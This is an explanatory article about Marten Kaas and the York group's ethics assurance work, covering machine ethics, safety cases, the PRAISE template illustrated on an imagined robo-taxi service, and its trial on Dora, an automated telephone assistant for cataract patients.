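# Marten Kaas on ethical assurance arguments for AI and autonomous systems

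## Marten Kaas, machine ethics and the safety case

Marten H. L. Kaas is a philosopher of artificial intelligence who studies how to make machines behave ethically and how to justify the claim that a particular AI system is safe, or ethically acceptable, to use. He worked on the second question at the University of York with Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The group extended this approach from safety to ethics.

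The results can't all support equally strong conclusions. They include a general template, which the group worked through on an imagined taxi service. They also include a good deal of philosophical argument and a trial on a real system that telephones patients. A template can show that a line of reasoning is coherent, but a trial is needed to show whether people can fill it in with real evidence.

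Kaas studied biology and philosophy for his bachelor's and master's degrees at McMaster University in Canada, according to Science of Intelligence's profile *Marten Kaas*. He completed his doctorate at University College Cork in 2022, under Joel Walmsley, and worked at York in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation on the safety of robots and AI. The programme is now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, according to the foundation's page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. Kaas's papers give a York address as late as June 2024, but he has since moved to Berlin. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists his current post as postdoctoral researcher at the Charité, the city's university hospital. Science of Intelligence also lists him as a postdoctoral researcher on *Ethics of intelligence*, a project of a Berlin research cluster that runs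 from 2019 to 2026. His task there is to develop an ethics process and guidelines for basic research, according to Berlin Science Week's *Marten Kaas*.

The York work was only partly Kaas's. The central paper, *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023), set out PRAISE, the group's template for arguing that the use of an AI system is ethically acceptable. Porter led the writing. Kaas, the last named of four authors, wrote the discussion of transparency, which was also his research topic at York. He is first author of the paper on the trial, *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and Lim, 2023), which applied the template to Dora, the telephone system. He is also first author of *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024), on the theory of safety knowledge, which argued that a safety case can give knowledge, though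 of a fallible kind. He alone wrote *The perfect technological storm* (Kaas, 2024), on moral complacency, people's readiness to let machines take over their responsibilities.

### Raising an ethical machine

Before York, Kaas worked on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines whose own decisions are ethically sound. The usual classification of approaches comes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. In AIhub's summary, a top-down approach formalises a specific ethical theory and builds it into the machine, while a bottom-up approach lets the machine learn from its environment or from a set of examples. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

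In the 2021 book chapter *Raising Ethical Machines*, Kaas argued that all top-down approaches are fundamentally limited. Kaas defines rigidity, a key term in the chapter, as an inability to act in situations that nobody explicitly accounted for. This matters because almost everything a machine does around people can help or harm them. Kaas's example is a robot that looks after elderly people or children, which could do harm merely by recharging at the wrong moment. Suppose its designers had given it a rule never to leave a resident who has asked for help. That rule would not help on a night when the battery is low and the resident is asleep but tends to wake up confused at three in the morning. The designers could add a rule for that situation, but there would still be others they hadn't accounted for.

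At Cork, Kaas examined machine-learning techniques for the task and preferred reinforcement learning, which he defines as a form of machine learning that uses evaluative feedback to cultivate desired behaviour. The machine acts, gets a score for what it did, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that score well. Its trainers need to be able to tell better conduct from worse, but they do not need to specify the best conduct in advance. In supervised learning, the other obvious candidate, each training example comes with the correct answer, so somebody has to know the right act in every case beforehand.

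Kaas's Cork thesis, *Implementing machine ethics* (2022), defended the same conclusion and two broader claims. The first is that intelligent machines differ in kind from all earlier tools because they combine autonomy with intelligence, can learn, and serve general purposes. The second is that their abilities still derive from humans, and that they lack the normative commitments humans have. This lack of commitments is slightly at odds with the programme of raising ethical machines. If a well-raised machine has no commitments of its own, it is not obvious what would keep its conduct good in situations unlike its training, and unfamiliar situations were the original problem with rules. Kaas concludes from the lack of commitments that people should take special care where a machine stands in for considered human judgement.

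The main objection to the bottom-up method is that a machine may learn the wrong thing from us. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) pointed out that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or the principles they could reasonably defend, and that we find out about the two in different ways. Some researchers have proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences from how they actually behave. This method reveals people's principles only where their conduct happens to live up to them.

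Kaas's version is partly protected from this objection, because a trainer scores the machine's conduct and can do so by a defensible principle, whatever most people do. But somebody has to choose the principle and turn it into a score, which brings back much of the top-down work that the method was meant to avoid. Kaas's definition doesn't help either, because under it a machine can count as ethical if its behaviour matches what humans consider desirable or acceptable, and humans have considered some dreadful things acceptable.

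His later work looks like a partial answer. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, his 2025 chapter *Simulating Moral Exemplars* proposes training machines in simulated environments to imitate simulated moral exemplars. The idea draws on a branch of virtue ethics that starts from admirable people instead of rules. A machine trained this way would copy the best conduct rather than the average, though someone would still have to choose the exemplars. Other researchers have combined the two approaches by writing a moral theory into the reward. They tested this in social-dilemma games, where each player gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all are. The experiments show that a reward can represent classical moral frameworks, though the games are very different from a care home at night.

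### Why engineers began to write safety cases

Even if somebody raised a machine well, its buyer would still need a way to know that the raising had worked. An inspector can at least read the rules of a rule-based system. With a learned system, confidence has to come from test results and records of use, plus an argument that connects them to the claim that the system is fit for use. Safety engineers had been writing such arguments for decades.

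Safety cases were introduced because the older way of regulating had gone wrong. According to Kaas and Habli, safety practice in the petrochemical, nuclear and railway industries was at first largely reactive. An accident led to an investigation, and then to changes meant to stop the same accident from happening again. Regulators set technical requirements and companies met them, but companies came to focus more on compliance than on understanding their own risks. The standards also held back new technology because regulators could not keep pace with it.

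The best-known turning point is the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. According to Porter and colleagues, the British offshore industry's formal move to safety cases came out of the public inquiry chaired by Lord Cullen. Under this approach, an operator has to meet the standards and also show that it has systematically looked for the risks of its own system and has them under control.

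Industries adopted safety cases because of complexity as well as accidents. Porter and colleagues give the example of the car industry, whose standard ISO 26262 requires safety cases because the electronics inside cars and the supply chains behind them were growing more complex. When dozens of firms each supply a part, somebody has to explain why the whole car is safe.

It is hard to tell how much the safety case itself has improved safety because, as Kaas and Habli note, more proactive safety management and a wider safety culture also contributed. The history therefore gives good reason to think safety cases are useful, but it doesn't show how useful they are.

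A safety case is an argument that a system is *acceptably* safe in a particular context. Complete freedom from harm is rarely possible in a complex system, so engineers work with risk, the likelihood and severity of harm. The context matters because a case for a lift in an office gives little reason to think the same lift would be safe in a mine. Engineers expect the document to justify confidence in the safety claim and to explain the system's safety to people who did not build it. These aims can conflict, since too much technical detail may obscure the explanation.

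### From Toulmin's argument to a tree of claims

A safety case uses informal reasoning, so true premises do not guarantee its conclusion as they would in a mathematical proof. This reasoning follows a model from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who wanted to explain how people justify claims in ordinary life and in court.

Toulmin's stock example concerns a man called Harry. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which licenses the step from the data to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The relevant statutes provide backing for the warrant. The conclusion carries the qualifier "presumably" because there might be a rebuttal, for instance that both of Harry's parents were foreigners. Philosophers call reasons like these defeasible, meaning that they support a claim until something defeats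 them.

In the 1990s, researchers at York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw this kind of argument as a diagram. The goal at the top is the claim that the whole argument supports. A strategy below it explains how the sub-goals, the claims on the next level down, together support that goal. Each sub-goal either splits again or ends in a "solution", GSN's term for a reference to a piece of evidence. Boxes at the side record the context and the assumptions.

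A case for an ordinary passenger lift might run like this:

- Top claim: the lift in this office block is acceptably safe for daily use by staff and visitors.
  - Context: it carries at most eight people, and a technician services it every month.
  - Strategy: take each hazard on the engineers' list in turn and argue that it is under control.
    - Sub-claim: the car will not fall.
      - Evidence: the strength certificate for the cables, the latest inspection for wear, and a test of the emergency brake.
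    - Sub-claim: the doors on each floor open only when the car is there.
      - Evidence: records of a test of the door locks on every floor.
    - Sub-claim: people trapped in the car can get help quickly.
      - Evidence: none yet.

The last line shows why the notation is useful. GSN marks a claim that still lacks support with a small diamond, so a reader who knows nothing about lifts can spot it and ask what is missing. Readers can question the other branches too. A strength certificate describes the cables only as they were when they left the factory, so the argument also needs the inspection for wear. In Toulmin's terms, wear is a possible rebuttal, and the inspection answers it.

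But the tree is only as good as the list it works through. If the engineers never thought of a flooded lift shaft, there is no sub-claim about flooding and no diamond to mark the gap, so the drawing looks finished. Someone with outside knowledge has to notice the omission, which is a large part of the reason for showing a case to people who didn't write it.

Kaas and Habli also use a lift to show how people can disagree about what "acceptably" means. Two people may agree that the lift's cables are a hundred times stronger than any load they will carry, yet one calls the lift safe while the other thinks the threshold should be a thousand. The tree can record which threshold was used, but tests on the cables won't show that it was the right one.

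### Beyond safety

The notation can also be used for properties other than safety. Engineers call this kind of argument an assurance case when it is about any property of a system, and several groups have now written assurance cases about ethical properties. Some cover one property at a time. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) wrote one about the fairness of a system that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure.

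Their discussion of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, best shows why they want an argument when statisticians already have plenty of measures of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was discriminatory because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Others soon replied that the program was fair because a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

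Each side could cite a recognised statistical measure, but no one could determine from the numbers alone which measure ought to count. The company that developed COMPAS also denied that the system was biased, but it has not made public either the system or its reasons for preferring some measures over others. An assurance case would have required the company to write those reasons down. That might not have ended the dispute, but critics would have had an argument to examine as well as a set of error rates.

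## The ethics assurance template and its imagined robo-taxi

An argument about fairness alone leaves other ethical questions open. A taxi company could treat all its passengers equally and still film everyone on the street, or put the city's drivers out of work. PRAISE brings these questions together in a single argument, which its users fill in for a particular system. Porter and colleagues illustrated it with an imagined driverless taxi service that takes people from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area.

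The top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. The group framed the claim around use because a claim about use also covers design. People can misuse an impeccably built system, and careful use can't make up for unethical development.

Under the group's definition, a use is ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. Affected stakeholders are the people and organisations that gain from the system's use, bear its risks or have their autonomy limited by it. An objection counts only if it is reasonable. For example, the taxi operator might object to a low speed limit near a school because slower journeys earn less, but it probably could not justify that objection to the children's parents.

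### Why justice comes first

Public and private bodies published more than eighty sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019. Porter and colleagues noticed, as others had, that these overlap heavily with the four classical principles of biomedical ethics. Medical staff had found those principles usable, which suggested that engineers and operators might too. In PRAISE they become four claims:

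- **Beneficence:** the use of the system benefits the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence:** it does not cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** it does not unduly limit their capacity to live and act by their own reasons.
- **Justice:** the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall equitably across everyone affected.

Transparency is a fifth, supporting principle, which covers the information people need in order to check the other claims.

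The justice claim sits directly under the top claim because of how the group defines acceptability. A large total benefit does not answer the objection of a resident who bears the risk and gets none of the benefit. That resident cares about who gains and at whose expense, which the justice claim addresses. The group uses "equitable" to mean more than equal shares, since a fair distribution has to take account of existing injustices between groups.

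The other three claims supply the facts about who gets what. For beneficence, the people writing a case list every group that could benefit, then record what kind of benefit each would get, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. Estimating likelihood requires empirical evidence, while perhaps only the group itself can explain how much a benefit matters. They also need a plan for monitoring the benefit over the system's lifetime. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The people writing the case put the results in a table called the benefits matrix.

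Non-maleficence works the same way, with severity in place of importance, and produces a matrix of residual risks, which are those that remain after engineers have managed the hazards. Some risk is permissible. For example, we allow careful drivers to drive to the shops even though this puts other people in slight danger.

The autonomy argument has to cover both people's reasoning and their physical control. The system should not manipulate or deceive people, and it should respond to the features of the world that they would agree are relevant. A woman alone in a robo-taxi at night, for example, might not want it to stop for a drunken stag party. People should be able to give informed consent, or trustworthy regulators should give it for them where asking everyone is impossible. People also need an effective way to stop or avoid a malfunctioning vehicle. It may be better for a robo-taxi to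 stop safely before it hands over control, so that passengers don't take the blame for a crash they had no real chance of preventing. These findings go into the third matrix.

### Three groups and one taxi service

Porter and colleagues do not fill in the matrices for the robo-taxi, but their lists and examples for passengers, pedestrians and human taxi drivers come to roughly this:

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Possible limits on autonomy |
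|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Unwanted fellow passengers; too little time or skill to take control |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, being filmed, bias if the training data do not represent local people | No easy way to opt out; pressure to change daily habits |
| Human taxi drivers | None of their own | Loss of work | Sharing the road with vehicles they cannot stop |

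The full list of groups also includes the workers who build and run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council, most of whom stand to make or save money.

The group next looks for what it calls, following Hansson, problematic role combinations. No group may bear risk without any benefit. A group that bears risk for only a minimal benefit must get a larger one or some compensation, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. The taxi drivers' situation violates the first condition, since they may lose their jobs and get nothing in return. If cleaner air counts as a benefit to them, it is a minimal one, and the city would still owe them compensation. Pedestrians could be in the same position if the streets become only slightly safer. If nobody can remove such a combination, the group's working assumption is that deploying the system would be unacceptable.

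The next step is to check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. Passengers as a whole might benefit while disabled passengers can't get into the cars. Or the new service might change local transport so that residents on low incomes have to go further to find a fare they can afford. A table with one row for "passengers" can hide the first problem, so a separate check is useful even after every group has passed the test of roles.

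Specialists from several disciplines then meet with the affected groups, or with representatives they trust, to discuss what remains and try to reach reflective equilibrium. This method is associated with the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it to work out principles of justice, but here the participants apply it to one decision. They move back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles (including ones outside PRAISE) and technical, financial or legal facts, proposing changes as they go. They reach equilibrium when everyone can endorse the distribution without further changes or unpalatable compromises.

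For the robo-taxi, Porter and colleagues imagine that agreement might depend on several conditions:

- The operator or council pays for taxi drivers to retrain or helps them move to other jobs.
- The council publishes air-quality data and reviews the service if the air falls below an agreed standard.
- Planners alter the area to suit vulnerable passengers and pedestrians.
- Developers and the operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
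- Someone consults residents again to make sure the service isn't unduly steering their daily behaviour.

The taxi is imaginary, and so are the people who agree to these terms. The example does show that the steps fit together and that the template can help identify a group that a sales pitch would leave out. But the same four people invented both the drivers' complaint and its remedy. A real driver of sixty might find retraining worthless, and a real council might refuse to pay. The example also can't show whether working through the template reveals problems its authors hadn't already thought of.

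### Scanlon's test in place of Rawls's veil

In a meeting of this kind, the operator will probably have better lawyers than the pedestrians, and a powerful party could keep refusing any distribution that did not favour it. Philosophers in the social contract tradition have proposed different ways to prevent this. Rawls asked people to choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what position they hold in society. If you might turn out to be the taxi driver, you have a reason to care what happens to taxi drivers. T. M. Scanlon let people know who they are but assumed that they want a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject.

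Porter and colleagues admit that both are idealisations, and they prefer Scanlon's for practical reasons. An operator's finance director can't forget their own role, but a chairperson can ask the director to justify a proposal to the drivers across the table and point out when the answer only serves the company. The group therefore recommends that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on its aim, and that the most vulnerable of the people who bear risk be adequately represented.

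### Does a fair distribution settle the matter?

The argument depends mostly on the step from "the distribution is equitable" to "nobody could reasonably reject the system". A counterexample is a service that exposes everybody to the same very high risk. This does not defeat PRAISE, because the justice argument also draws separately on the conclusions of the other three arguments, so the risks must be tolerable in themselves, however evenly they are distributed.

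The template deals less well with alternatives, because it has no separate claim that the system is better than the other options. Suppose the robo-taxis bring modest benefits that are shared fairly, but the council could have spent the same money on night buses that would have helped everyone more. A resident could agree that the distribution is fair and still reasonably reject the decision. Somebody might raise the buses during the meeting, but the template doesn't ensure that anyone will.

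The argument may also be circular. Porter and colleagues leave open what makes a limit on autonomy "undue", and they allow participants to reconsider the question during the justice argument. If participants can answer it only by asking whether the people concerned could reasonably reject the limit, the argument assumes part of what it is meant to support.

Actual agreement can also differ from the definition. Drivers who need money this month might accept poor terms that they could reasonably have rejected. Conversely, the standard of no unpalatable compromises gives every party nearly a veto, and the group offers no rule for resolving a deadlock. So a fair distribution is good evidence of acceptability but does not guarantee it. The group does not claim otherwise, since it describes each part of the argument as giving defeasible reasons.

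### Are principles any use?

Some critics would reject the template before considering its robo-taxi example. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argued that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn called them meaningless because terms such as "beneficence" and "sustainability" are so vague that a company can define them to fit a product it has already planned. Munn noted that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability.

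The charge of isolation concerns the workplaces where people build these systems. Munn cited an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which software developers told to consider their profession's code of ethics decided no differently from a control group. Principles are also toothless, because they carry no penalties. Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its AI work, but gave it no power to stop a project. Munn concluded that writing principles is harmful because it uses money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere.

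Porter and colleagues call these criticisms incisive and reply to each. They define their terms and give users a place to reason about conflicts between principles. The practical work Munn prefers, such as checking where a dataset came from, can serve as evidence under the principle of non-maleficence. Companies will find it harder to ignore principles as regulators build them into guidance and approval.

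The reply to the charge of meaninglessness is the best of these. A company that lists "justice" as a principle commits itself to very little, whereas a rule that no group may bear risk without benefit would have forced the taxi operator to do something about the drivers. Words like "undue" are still vague, but there are fewer of them, and critics can see where they are. The other replies depend on what other people do. A template can't make a firm complete it honestly, and it is effective only if a regulator or buyer refuses systems that lack a convincing case.

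Casuists within medical ethics raise a different objection. They hold that hard cases are unique and should be judged by comparison with clearer ones, so relying on four principles can make us less sensitive to what a situation demands. A casuist might start from how the city treated its taxi drivers when ride-hailing apps arrived. Porter and colleagues answer that reasoning from cases can complement principles, which need judgement to apply anyway, and that nobody should use PRAISE as a checklist. Their procedure leaves room for such reasoning, because participants bring their intuitive judgements about the case to the final meeting. They also claim only that their principles are a promising way to reach ethically acceptable uses of AI, and accept that other approaches could work as well.

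### What to measure and whom to count

Porter and colleagues identify measurement as the main practical limitation. Engineers know how to estimate the chance of a collision, but there is no settled method for measuring a pedestrian's anxiety, the harm of being filmed or the loss of a choice, and no agreed threshold for how much of each is tolerable. Baseline data from before the system was introduced may also be scarce. The group suggests that users record the uncertainty in the matrices and consider it when they deliberate. Recording it is honest, but people must still compare a collision rate with an impression, and they may give the rate more weight than it deserves.

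It is also unclear how far the list of affected people should extend. The group asks whether it should include the people who mine the minerals, make the chips and label the training images. It might also include future generations, who will live with the environmental effects. A short list keeps the work manageable, but Porter and colleagues warn that it can become "wilful myopia".

This matters more for PRAISE than for an ordinary safety case, because PRAISE defines acceptability in terms of everyone affected. If the authors leave out an underpaid image labeller, they haven't shown that the labeller couldn't reasonably reject the system. They would do better to openly narrow the claim, for instance to acceptability for people in the city, than to make the broad claim based on a short list of affected people. Thomas, Roberts and Mökander (2025) argued in *The case for a broader approach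 to AI assurance* that assurance should address "hidden" harms in the development of AI.

### A more participatory alternative

In October 2021, about five months before the York group first posted its template, Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute proposed a looser method in *Ethical Assurance*. A project team chooses its own ethical goals and builds an argument for them while it designs, develops and deploys the system. Burr and Leslie's example is an imagined hospital tool that predicts which patients will get worse. The team starts with health equity, then adds explainability when it realises that patients also need to understand and consent to their treatment. The two goals can support each other, or the team can write a separate case for each.

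Burr and Leslie doubted that ethical templates should come from above. They thought a pattern would have more legitimacy if it emerged from several real cases that had converged on the same structure, or from deliberation with the people affected. They also simplified the notation so that more people could take part. Participation can also supply a missing step in the argument, because a test result may show that a system meets some mathematical measure of fairness without showing why that measure was the right one to use. One reason they suggest is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts discussed the options and chose it.

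PRAISE is a compromise by comparison, with a structure fixed in advance that affected people are meant to help fill in and perhaps revise. A team free to choose its goals could pick explainability and never consider the taxi drivers. I would expect the fixed structure to be better at catching such omissions, if not for the problem of who draws up the list of groups. Burr and Leslie's method has an advantage at the start of a project, when the team is meant to ask whether AI is the right solution at all, which is the question about night buses.

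The two groups have since worked together. Burr, Leslie, Kaas, Porter and Habli co-wrote the report *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (2024) with Arana and others. The Turing Institute also worked with York to build a free, open-source tool for writing assurance cases, according to the British government's case study *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*. Two publicly funded projects, in healthcare and aviation, use the method, according to Burr's talk abstract *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of AI*.

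### PRAISE at York now

The University of York still promotes PRAISE to practitioners and offers a guidance brochure for newcomers. Its *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* repeats the group's hope that the template could become a "gold standard" and places it in a suite with two safety methods, AMLAS for machine-learning components and SACE for autonomous systems in complex environments.

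In March 2025 the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published a larger framework, the BIG Argument, whose initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025) describes it as a way to build a safety case for a whole AI system, covering social as well as technical questions. PRAISE provides the ethical side. According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, the framework also extends to systems built on frontier and general-purpose models, so the template is now intended for far more than a taxi service in one city.

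Porter and colleagues said the template would succeed if people could fill it in, if it brought up issues that other methods miss, and if working through it led to concrete changes that made a system's effects fairer. Those criteria can be tested only on a real system, and York's page on PRAISE names only one application, Dora.

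## The trial on Dora, a telephone assistant for patients

Dora is an automated assistant that telephones patients after routine hospital treatment, asks about their symptoms and identifies which patients need to speak to a clinician. Ufonia, a company in Oxford, developed it. By 2023, twelve National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, had commissioned it. In July 2023, Kaas and colleagues presented the first attempt to apply PRAISE to a real system. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia.

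### From the operating theatre to the telephone

Hospitals use Dora most widely after cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of an eye with an artificial one. Most patients recover well, so a hospital that sees all of them again spends a lot of staff time confirming that nothing is wrong.

Administrators book patients into a Dora clinic much as they would book them in with a nurse, then send Ufonia the list. About three weeks after the operation, Dora calls the patient, who can use a landline. Software turns the patient's words into text, classifies what they mean and selects a reply, which a synthetic voice reads out. The questions cover redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). Ufonia's staff check the quality of calls before the results go back to the hospital. A clinician then calls the patients who may have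 a problem, and the hospital can discharge the others or book surgery on their second eye.

### How many patients does Dora miss?

As evidence of accuracy, the team used a then-unpublished study. An ophthalmologist listened to each call and, without seeing Dora's decision, decided whether the patient needed further review. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the ophthalmologist thought needed review (sensitivity; 95% confidence interval 85–98%) and cleared 86% of those the ophthalmologist would have discharged (specificity; 95% confidence interval 80–92%).

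The study has since appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *eClinicalMedicine*, with the counts behind the percentages. *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) compared 195 of Dora's decisions with the doctors'. The doctors wanted to review 64 patients, and Dora missed four of them. It also flagged 18 of the 131 patients whom the doctors would have discharged.

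Dora's miss rate of 6% is the share of patients it wrongly clears among those doctors would want to review, not among everyone it calls. In a thousand calls with the same mix of patients, doctors would want to review about 330 people, and Dora would clear about 20 of them. The sample was small, so the confidence interval is wide, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 50.

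When a clinician called the four missed patients back, none needed further review. That is reassuring, but four is a small number. Nobody in the study had a detached retina or endophthalmitis, a dangerous infection inside the eye, so the study couldn't test whether Dora would catch either.

The doctors also had only the telephone call to judge from, so both they and Dora could miss a problem without symptoms. This later happened with a Dutch version of the system. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* describes four patients without symptoms whose problems were found only at a face-to-face appointment, after both Dora and the clinician reviewing the calls had missed them.

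The two ophthalmologists in the British study, Ernest Lim and Aisling Higham, later joined Ufonia and co-wrote the PRAISE case study. They didn't know Dora's decisions when they made their own, which limits the scope for bias, but decisions by doctors with no later tie to the company would have been a stronger standard for judging Dora's.

The team had three other kinds of evidence:

- **Efficiency:** in a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed a clinician's appointment. That is 60% of completed calls but only 44% of all calls.
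- **Acceptability:** 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.
- **Cost:** an economic analysis compared 97 patients who had standard follow-up with 92 who had Dora, and put the saving at about £2,550 in total.

Meinert and colleagues later estimated that Dora saved £35.18 per patient in staff costs. This estimate leaves out the cost of Dora itself, which a hospital would need to subtract to know whether it had saved money overall.

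### Four workshops and four groups

The team worked through PRAISE in four workshops, each on different parts of the template. The discussions were semi-structured, with questions from the template and room to follow up on the answers. Before discussing justice, the team held a workshop on transparency to bring out the assumptions behind their earlier claims. One assumption was that Dora's consistency would improve patients' health. They left out environmental damage to limit the scope.

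The main benefits and risks that Kaas and colleagues identified were these:

| Group | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Consistent care, convenience, no travel costs; for some, no human prejudice | Missed complications, difficulty expressing themselves, biased software, loss of private data |
| Clinicians | Less repetitive work, more time for skilled work | Less practice for trainees, a workload of only hard cases, unclear legal liability |
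| Healthcare providers | Lower costs, more capacity, better performance against targets | Too many referrals, incompatible computer systems, complaints, legal claims |
| Ufonia | Profit and reputation | Financial loss, legal claims, bad publicity |

The evidence behind these entries is uneven. The acceptability survey supports the claim that patients find Dora convenient. Ufonia had assessed risks to patients' health through a standard engineering analysis of how the system might fail and what would follow, and NHS safety standards also applied. The team had much less evidence for its entries on clinicians.

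### Why clinicians may come off worst

The workshops' main finding was that Dora might benefit the frontline clinicians whose patients it calls, but that this depends largely on what their employer does with the time it frees. A doctor who no longer makes routine calls could spend the afternoon learning a new procedure or could get a longer list of difficult patients. The team found that less routine work might therefore relieve burnout or make it worse.

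*Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, April 2026) later reviewed Dora's routine use at two NHS trusts. Dora flagged 446 patients, whom clinicians then called back, but only 75 went on to need a change of treatment or an extra appointment. Most of the patients they called were fine, so the work left to clinicians isn't all hard cases, but Dora also relieves them of less routine work than one might hope.

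The healthcare provider agrees to use Dora, and individual doctors generally have no opportunity to consent. Even if they did, many may not understand the system well enough to give informed consent. It is also unclear how far the law would hold a doctor liable for following a bad recommendation from Dora or rejecting a good one.

Kaas and colleagues therefore warned that the frontline clinician could become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Here the clinician would absorb the blame and protect the company and the hospital.

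An incident in the 2026 evaluation shows how hard it can be to assign blame fairly. A patient told Dora that their eye was white and painless and their vision was good, but also asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call as a potential concern, but one of Ufonia's human checkers changed the result to "no concerns". The patient later went to hospital with new symptoms and turned out to have a fragment of the old lens still in the eye.

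At both trusts, a clinician reviewed the summary reports before the hospital discharged patients. If a clinician had relied on the altered result, they would have given final approval to a decision that somebody else had got wrong. Higham and colleagues do not report that anyone blamed a clinician. The case also shows that adding a human check can introduce errors as well as catch them.

### Eighty calls at once

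Giving clinicians more control would reduce the unfairness, but it would also remove much of the reason to use Dora. Kaas and colleagues gave the example of a clinic list of 80 patients. Dora can call them all at the same time, but a doctor can't listen to all 80 conversations and step in when one goes badly.

In the accuracy study, an ophthalmologist supervised every call and could take over. The average call lasted almost seven and a half minutes, so supervising 80 calls one after another would take a doctor nearly ten hours. This would save the doctor little or no time compared with making the calls.

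Clinicians can keep some control by deciding which patients are suitable before the call, and by reading the reports afterwards and phoning anyone they are worried about. Whether this is enough to make it fair to hold them responsible depends on how informative the report is and how long they have to read it.

The team pointed out that NHS clinicians already follow many procedures that others chose, so the limits that come with Dora may not be "undue", to use PRAISE's term. I don't find this very reassuring, because a restriction can be normal and still unfair, particularly if it comes with a new kind of liability. Kaas and colleagues left open whether the limits are undue.

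The team found no clear case of a group in an unacceptable position, but only by assuming that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not undue. The template leaves "undue" vague, so the conclusion about clinicians depended on how the team interpreted that word.

### Patients whom Dora may serve worse

The workshops also identified patients who might get worse care than others. These include people who don't speak English as a first language, have more complicated needs, dislike talking on the telephone or are socially isolated. Patients who can't use Dora may still benefit if it frees appointments. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up was six weeks before Dora was introduced, and the target afterwards was three to four weeks.

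The accuracy study by Meinert and colleagues excluded people with cognitive difficulties or hearing impairment and people who did not speak fluent English. One participant with autism found the call extremely distressing. The researchers learned of this only because the participant contacted them, and they noted that their random selection of interviewees would probably have missed it.

Higham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well the calls worked for patients of different ages, genders or ethnic groups. But clinicians had already selected patients who could hold a conversation in English. Of 64 Asian patients, 63% completed the call, compared with 78% of white patients. That gap could be due to chance, but with so few patients from minority groups, the study could also easily have missed a real difference.

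Kaas and colleagues proposed several adjustments for patients and clinicians:

- Patients could choose a call from a human, or get a number to ring if they are worried.
- Providers or Ufonia could reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure.
- Providers could clarify who is responsible for what, and give clinicians support and opportunities to develop their skills.
- Providers or Ufonia could press for legislation that sets out clinicians' duties when they use AI.
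- Providers could explain more clearly to patients and clinicians how Dora affects them.

These would help, but hospitals and legislators would have to do most of the work. The list doesn't include a promise by Ufonia to cover clinicians' legal costs, which a frontline doctor at the workshop might well have asked for.

### How good a test was it?

The trial gives better evidence that people can fill in PRAISE than that it meets the other criteria Porter and colleagues set for it. The team worked through the whole argument for a real system and attached real evidence to parts of it. However, the three York authors had co-written the template, and they worked with people who knew Dora very well. A hospital with only the published instructions might find the template much harder to fill in.

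Kaas and colleagues also reported that the template brought out issues that people might otherwise have overlooked, especially clinicians' autonomy. They didn't compare it with another method, so we can't tell whether an ordinary discussion or a different checklist would have done the same. Either might have, because Habli and Porter had already co-written a paper on accountability for clinical AI in 2020, and the case study cites another of their papers, which warns that clinicians may become "liability sinks". People who came to the workshops with this concern may not have needed a template to raise it.

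The workshops produced proposals for concrete changes, but the paper does not report that anyone had carried them out. The results were interim, and the people the changes would affect had not yet discussed them. Patient representatives, regulators and a wider range of frontline clinicians were due to take part later. Ufonia's authors had an interest in a favourable result, though a company would not choose to advertise the finding about clinicians.

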